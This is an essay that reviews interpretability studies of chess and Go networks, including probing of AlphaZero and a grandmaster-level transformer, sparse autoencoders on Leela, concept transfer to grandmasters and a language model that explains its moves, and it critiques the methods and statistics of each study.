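A transformer with 270 million parameters, which plays at grandmaster level without search, contrasts most sharply with AlphaZero. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves, without self-play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. The probes' accuracy reached about 80–85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15; guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" as the network optimises for winning.

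In AlphaZero, a few of Stockfish's scores become harder to read in the later blocks, but most concepts stay readable. The results for the two networks may differ because the probes received different inputs. AlphaZero's probes received a block's activations for all 64 squares. The transformer represents a position and one possible move as 79 tokens, each with 1,024 numbers per layer. Two of the three probing methods used only the token from which the network produces its estimate for the move, and that token is about 1.3% of the layer's output.

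Near the end of the network, that token needs to contain little more than the estimate. Once the network has used information about knight outposts to compute the estimate, the token no longer needs to hold that information. The concepts would therefore fade even if every step of the calculation were familiar to a human player.

The third method uses all 79 tokens, so it should be a better test of the "alien" reading. Its accuracy also falls with depth, but this is weak evidence about the network because the probe never worked well. On standard chess it scored 57–67%, 12 to 17 points below logistic regression on the single token. That token is among the probe's inputs, so the probe could in principle have done at least as well. The shortfall must come from fitting the probe, perhaps because of the penalty or the shortage of data.

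There is also a puzzle about the method behind the 85% figure. It looks for weights v that give a higher total to a position with the concept (activations r⁺) than to one without it (r⁻), by minimising

λ(|v₁| + … + |v₁₀₂₄|) + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

Both parts of the formula reach their minimum of zero when every weight is zero, so a probe that detects nothing minimizes the formula as printed. The actual procedure must have avoided this, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap between the two totals, but the paper doesn't explain how.

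Evidence from other transformers favours the explanation that late layers specialise in producing the output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the calculations of a Leela Chess Zero network into simpler features. They switched off features to measure each one's effect on the probability of the chosen move, and then calculated

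share = (effect of features on the move's two squares) / (effect of features on all squares)

The share is the total effect of features on the squares where the piece starts and lands, divided by the total effect of features on all squares. Averaged over 1,000 positions, it rises with depth and comes close to 1 by layer 14, at the end of the network. Leela's policy head calculates each move's score from these two squares, so it makes sense that the information ends up there.

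The late-layer features that Lin and colleagues could interpret are also fairly familiar. One in layer 14 marks the square where the network's preferred move will land, and 99.2% of its activations are correct. Another in layer 13 marks squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate, though only 64.5% of its activations are correct. They could not interpret some features, so Leela may also contain unfamiliar ideas.

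Another transformer, Maia-2, shows almost no fading. It predicts the moves that human players of a given strength would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) averaged its activations over all tokens and probed for 172 concepts. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, which is also the last. Because Maia-2 has only two blocks and was trained on human moves, this result doesn't rule out fading in deeper networks, but it shows that human concepts can remain readable in the block just before the output.

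The most useful test would be to fit equally simple probes to the board tokens and the move token of the 270-million-parameter transformer, but nobody has done this yet. If concepts stayed readable in the board tokens, the network would not have lost them. If they became harder to read in both kinds of token while the network still played well, the "alien" interpretation would be more convincing, although the network could also be encoding the same human concepts nonlinearly.

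### The Chess960 test

Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, so memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to standard chess were less accurate on Chess960 for all six concepts and all three methods. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best method. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on general concepts.

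The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the paper's results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. The samples are also small. If each concept's test set had 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of 5 points, so a 7-point drop for one concept could easily be chance. An overall drop is still likely because every comparison shows one, though the three methods used the same positions and so aren't independent tests.

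Even a real drop may come from the probe rather than the network. A probe fitted to standard positions can learn features that merely accompany a concept, such as a typical arrangement of pieces around a knight outpost, and these may be missing in Chess960. Different people also compiled the two collections, and they may have defined the concepts differently.

Probes fitted only to Chess960 often did even worse, which Lomasov and colleagues see as a sign that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. But with five-fold cross-validation, each of these probes had to fit more than a thousand weights using at most 192 positions. The AlphaZero probes had hundreds of times as many positions. The network plays much worse in Chess960, so it probably depends on familiar positions to some extent, but the probes can't measure how much.

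### Strength without new concepts

Studying when concepts emerge requires checkpoints from throughout training. No chess study from 2026 appears to have repeated the what-when-where analysis of AlphaZero on such checkpoints, but two have examined fully trained networks whose playing strength the user can adjust.

Jiao and colleagues gave Maia-2 the same positions at 11 skill settings, choosing positions in which the network blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. In the lowest skill band, the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time, but the probes were about as accurate as in the highest band. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves, raised the share of best moves to 82.8%.

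Concepts became readable in AlphaZero's network while its play improved, but this doesn't show that they caused the improvement. In Maia-2, play can change greatly while the readable concepts stay the same. Some of AlphaZero's progress may likewise have come from better use of concepts it already encoded, especially after the probe for Stockfish's total score had levelled off.

Depth can also change with playing strength. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman switched off each attention head (a component that moves information between squares) in the eight-layer Maia-3 and measured the effect on the score of a knight fork. When the skill setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that affected the score increased by 0.88 layers, with no change to the network's parameters. A claim like "forks are in layer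 4" may therefore hold at only one skill setting.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make concepts easier for probes to detect, either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested probes on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Probes for what the paper calls the "strategic situation" scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is chance. AlphaZero had far more room to improve because it started with random parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B had already learned from large amounts of text.

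### The systems side by side

Only the self-play studies of chess and Hex tracked concepts through training, and their results differ on when most of the improvement occurs. Results on depth are more consistent. Patterns that are simple to detect tend to peak in early layers, while information tied to the next move tends to peak in late ones. Stockfish's threats score in AlphaZero is the clearest exception.

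| System | Training | Concepts | Depth | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Self-play | 209 | Most level off by block 10 of 20; mate threats keep rising; a few scores fade | Many improve from about 32k steps, 3% of the run |
| Hex network | Self-play | 9 | Short-term clearest in the last layers, long-term in the middle | About halfway; search before network |
| 4 × 5 chess | Self-play | 4 | No clear pattern reported | Material, then queen threats (round 30 of 100), then mate threats (round 50) |
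| 6 × 6 chess | Self-play | 4 | Queen threats and check mainly in the first and last layers | Material and mate threats readable before training |
| Two Go networks | Human games; self-play | 4 patterns, 30 terms | Patterns early, terms late | Not studied |
| Stockfish 14.1 | Engine evaluations | Stockfish's handwritten scores and simpler features | Higher after the first layer than at the input | Not studied |
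| 270-million-parameter transformer | Stockfish's evaluations of moves | 6 | 80–85% in early layers, 50–65% at layer 15 | Not studied |
| Maia-2 | Human moves | 172 | About 96% after both blocks | Not studied |

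## What does the network know that the chosen concepts miss?

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already defined. In AlphaZero, the probe scores for most of the 209 concepts level off by about block 10, so these concepts mainly describe the first half of the network. To find out what else the network has learned, researchers have to look for regularities in the activations first, then work out what those regularities mean in chess.

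### Two methods that need no labels

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* includes a first attempt at this with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method treats a block's output as a table Z with a row for each of the 64 squares and a column for each of the 256 channels. None of the numbers is negative. It then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

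Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of F is a factor, a combination of channel values that keeps recurring. Ω records how much of each factor every square contains. Suppose there are only three channels and two factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A square with the activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts of the first factor and one part of the second. Because factors add up and cannot cancel each other, each one tends to be easier to recognise as a part of the whole.

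McGrath and colleagues fitted 36 factors to each of the network's 20 blocks, 720 in all, using 10,000 positions. They drew each factor's weights on chessboards and tried to work out what it marked. Besides the patterns for diagonal moves and for the opposing pieces that can reach each square, they found one that appears to mark the player's own candidate moves, with higher weights for better moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

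Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the grid squares in late layers may no longer correspond to squares on the board, or that some factors are too complicated to understand without tracing how earlier layers produce them. The method also favours common patterns. Capturing a pattern that matters in one position out of a thousand hardly reduces the total error, so the 36 factors will represent other patterns, even if the rare one would interest a grandmaster most.

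The other method looks at single activations. For an activation a and an input x, which is 1 if a certain piece stands on a certain square and 0 otherwise, it calculates the covariance:

cov(a, x) = E[ax] − E[a]E[x]

E stands for the average over all positions. If a black pawn stands on e5 in a quarter of positions, and the activation is 2 in those positions and 0 in the rest, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If the pawn and the activation are unrelated, the covariance is 0.

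This is how McGrath and colleagues found the two activations on e4, one that keeps its meaning through all 20 layers and one that changes. They expect some information to persist because the policy head needs the positions of the pieces to put its probabilities on legal moves. They also found first-layer activations that respond to either a bishop or a queen on a given square, and others that respond to either a rook or a queen, so the network apparently groups pieces by how they move.

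Covariance is vulnerable to confounders, as the probes are. One first-layer activation on e4 detects an arrangement of pieces just below that square, but it also covaries with rooks on a1 and a8, which are too far away to affect it at that depth. The arrangement occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still in the corners. The method can also miss a relationship completely. In the earlier example, an activation that indicated whether the bishops were on opposite colours would have zero covariance with the position of either bishop. Later blocks probably compute many combinations like this.

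### Are there features that human games lack?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't, and to teach it to grandmasters. To check whether such knowledge was likely to exist, they first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the same network, and calculated the rank of the activations in each set. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation is always twice another, they contribute only one direction.

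| Place in the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last layer before the heads | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In the last layer, AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games, although they span slightly fewer at the input. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched for concepts in these two parts of the network.

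The difference in rank is only a hint. The rank counts a direction even if the activations hardly vary along it, so the extra 412 directions may be unimportant. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so its network may just draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position that occur in them. Comparing two separate samples of AlphaZero's games would show how much the rank varies by chance.

The measured input ranks are also curiously low. They are close to 736, the number of combinations of a piece and a square on a single board (64 squares for each side's king, queen, rooks, bishops and knights, and 48 for its pawns), but the input contains eight boards. With real game histories the rank should have been much higher, so the researchers may have entered the positions without those histories.

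### From a search tree to a concept

Schut and colleagues next chose positions where the networks of two late-training versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, ranked different moves first. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one under the Elo formula. (The preprint gives 68%, which would correspond to a gap of about 130 points.) AlphaZero learned whatever explains these differences late in training, so that knowledge is less likely to be elementary.

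They then ran the search on each position and compared the line of play it chose with inferior lines it had also explored. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because it contains more of some concept, and that a weighted sum of activations can measure that concept. This leads to a search for the vector of weights v with the smallest total size that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

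z⁺(t) denotes the activations t plies into the chosen line, z⁻(t) the activations at the same point in an inferior line, and the dot a weighted sum. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. The researchers added inferior lines that branch off at later moves to narrow down the possible vectors. As printed, the formula has the same gap as the one for the 270-million-parameter transformer, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition.

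Unlike a probe, this procedure needs no human labels, and it uses the search as well as the network. But it can find concepts that aren't there. If one search tree supplied ten steps and five inferior lines, a vector with 16,384 entries would have to meet only about 50 conditions, and many meaningless vectors would meet them.

Schut and colleagues therefore tried the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. In the last layer before the heads, the conditions held on unseen positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Chance would give about 50% in each case.

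They also steered AlphaZero with the vectors for the strategic themes:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(|z| / |v|)v

Here |z| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, α sets the size of the change, and β was 0.01. With this change, AlphaZero's network solved more of the puzzles on the same theme, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best on unseen positions. This is causal evidence from AlphaZero itself, which the probing study lacks. A comparison with random directions would make it stronger, because the formula mostly shrinks the activations. When α is 0.5, it halves them and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains.

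### Filtering out the familiar and the useless

A useful concept should help in positions other than the one it came from. Schut and colleagues tested this by trying to teach each concept to an earlier checkpoint of the network. For each vector, they collected other positions where the conditions held, which they call prototypes. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network's preferred move in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

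As a control, other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less, even on random test positions. In the examples in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that self-play reached only after 10,000 to 250,000 steps. The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

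The novelty filter came next. The researchers extracted the main directions of variation from the activations for human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty is 0.1. A vector passed if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 or 18 in every thousand passed both filters.

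A vector passes if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so it can pass even if people already know the concept it represents. Most of the vectors might be expected to pass anyway, because they came from AlphaZero's own games and search.

### The test on four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800, took part in the final test. All had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved these puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves and the lines behind them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

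| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 points, which fits 7 out of 16 rather than the 7 out of 15 it reports.)

All four improved. Results got better for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Even if the two declines were one puzzle each and the eight gains were as equal as possible, the usual formula would give about 0.32. The average gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker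 than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between, or with a lesson on unrelated positions. Only the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. The journal version acknowledges that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but argues that players at this level already do. But the lesson also showed them what kind of answer would count as correct. A grandmaster who learned only to distrust the natural move might score better without learning any particular concept. One way to check would be to teach each player another player's concepts, then test them on puzzles for the concepts they were originally assigned.

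The scoring could also have missed some learning. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one.

The puzzles give some idea of what these concepts are like. In one, the grandmaster played 9. Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero prefers 9. Bg5, which provokes the pawn move 9... h6 before the bishop retreats to e3. Provoking a weakness this way is an old idea, but the follow-up surprised the grandmaster's examiners. White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, then continues to develop. White is better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and would be lost without it.

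In another puzzle for the same concept, the plan is to advance a pawn to b4 in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four after it. According to the journal version, it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. The best description it gives is a combination of improving one's pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, each of which is familiar on its own.

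Another concept, playing for space instead of winning back a pawn, seems to have been impossible to learn from so few examples. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on this theme before the lesson but rejected such a move in a similar position afterwards.

### Larger dictionaries for Leela

Outsiders have searched Leela Chess Zero instead, usually with sparse autoencoders. These are small neural networks that describe activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For activations h, an autoencoder calculates feature strengths f and uses them to rebuild h as closely as possible, minimising

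|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt version and none of the feature strengths is negative. The penalty resembles the one on AlphaZero's probes, but there are no concept labels. As *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends the method for discovering unknown concepts, points out, the dictionary can have more entries than the activations have dimensions. A rare pattern can therefore get an entry of its own, which is unlikely with only 36 factors.

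Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this with a comparison of good and bad lines of play. Part of the dictionary was for features that the two lines share, and part for features that distinguish them. Poupart presents two cherry-picked features, one that seems to mark safe places for the king and another linked to rook threats. The separation worked poorly. A probe for telling good lines from bad ones scored 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the shared ones, while random guessing gives about 0.5.

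In 2026, Lin and colleagues built sparse replacements for all the computing parts of a Leela transformer. Three chess players rated how consistently each of the replacements' features responded to the same thing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

The features also explained a mistake that a list of chosen concepts would be unlikely to include. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to excessive concern with defence. Their analysis is detailed but covers only one position,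 and it still explains the mistake in ordinary chess terms.

Human descriptions often fit the features only loosely. For example, one feature is described as marking a rook or queen that will be lost because of a check. This fits 71.5% of the squares where the feature is active, but the feature is active on only 11.6% of the squares that fit the description. It must respond to something narrower that the researchers have no name for.

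It is also hard to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Jiao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Maia-2 and monitored how well the best single features matched 93 labelled properties, such as checks, open files and piece locations. This is a sensible way to check that a dictionary captures some chess concepts, but it can't show whether the remaining features mean anything. Maia-2 also learned from human moves, so dictionaries trained on it are unlikely to reveal ideas that people lack.

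### A language model that gives reasons

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) comes closest to having a chess network explain itself in words. Its system, QUEEN, connects a small language model to a Leela network. At every second layer, the language model can draw on the activations of a corresponding Leela layer. The language model first learned to use these activations to answer questions about the current board and the board after several further moves, such as which pieces can give check. It then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large commercial language model.

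To improve QUEEN, the researchers had it analyse the positions after three candidate moves. Another language model merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position, and the researchers trained QUEEN on the result. Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster in fast online games.

QUEEN depends heavily on Leela's activations. Before the first of the seven rounds, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the activations with a written list of the pieces, and the share of tactical puzzles in which QUEEN's first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. But this doesn't show that QUEEN's explanations match what Leela computes. The training selected explanations by whether their moves were good according to Stockfish, without checking the text against Leela's computations.

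The closest thing to a test used 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. The researchers see this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's choice and invent a justification. It also means that in those 538 positions, QUEEN was explaining a move Leela hadn't preferred, so its explanation could hardly describe Leela's decision.

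Another of their experiments suggests the link is even looser. They trained a second version that began with template explanations built from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's prose. After three rounds it was rated 2497, while the original was rated 2346 at the same stage. The same Leela network can therefore support strong play alongside explanations learned from quite different sources.

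GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the training can't teach QUEEN to describe motifs it has never seen described. QUEEN would therefore probably describe an unnamed idea in Leela as a familiar one, or leave it out. A proper test would switch off a feature in Leela, such as the one for the opponent's rook coverage, and check whether the explanation stops mentioning the rook's defence.

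### Can people learn what has no name?

People may be able to learn much of this knowledge even if nobody can yet put it into words. The grandmasters' results support this, though the study was small and uncontrolled. Go offers some support too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Lanctot's recollections of the years after AlphaGo's matches, including a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues. The study found that human players had improved thanks to the unusual moves of superhuman programs, which they learned from without anyone extracting concepts from a network.

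*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), however, concludes that the lines engines recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players, especially non-experts. In the puzzle with 9. Bg5, the idea of provoking a pawn move is easy to understand, but Bg5 is right only because a long line with a queen sacrifice works. A player could learn to consider such moves and still be unable to tell when they are sound. Part of AlphaZero's advantage may come from examining more positions than a person can learn to examine.

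Describing what makes a move good is difficult even with the engine's lines available. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models for yes/no properties that hold after Stockfish's best move but not after a weaker one. They then tested the properties on new positions from the same starting points. When asked directly, the model Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, often because it had picked an irrelevant detail such as the square a queen stood on. When it selected from general motifs it had found earlier by testing ideas on 200,000 positions, it averaged 29.6%, the best of eight models.

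Even that score is low. It is the worst of three accuracies on eight positions each, and random answers would average about 35%. Some properties do well, but the average is pulled down by those that score zero because they fail completely on one group. Press and Golubev say they measure whether the ideas generalise, not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning. The low scores may reflect the models' poor choice of properties more than any limit of human language, since the average rose to 66% when the researchers used the answers to pick the best property from all eight models.

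Both views may be partly right, because teaching a concept is different from describing it. The grandmasters received examples but no descriptions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones, so a truly new concept might need a new word.

The successes also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the method kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. It also assumed that each concept is a sparse weighted sum of activations. Many of the rejected vectors were probably noise, but some may have represented knowledge that doesn't fit this form.

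A larger study could distinguish learning a concept from being able to describe it. One group of strong players would see only examples of a concept, another would also get a written description, and a third would study examples of unrelated concepts. If the first group improved more than the third and the description made no difference, the players would have learned something specific that nobody had put into words.
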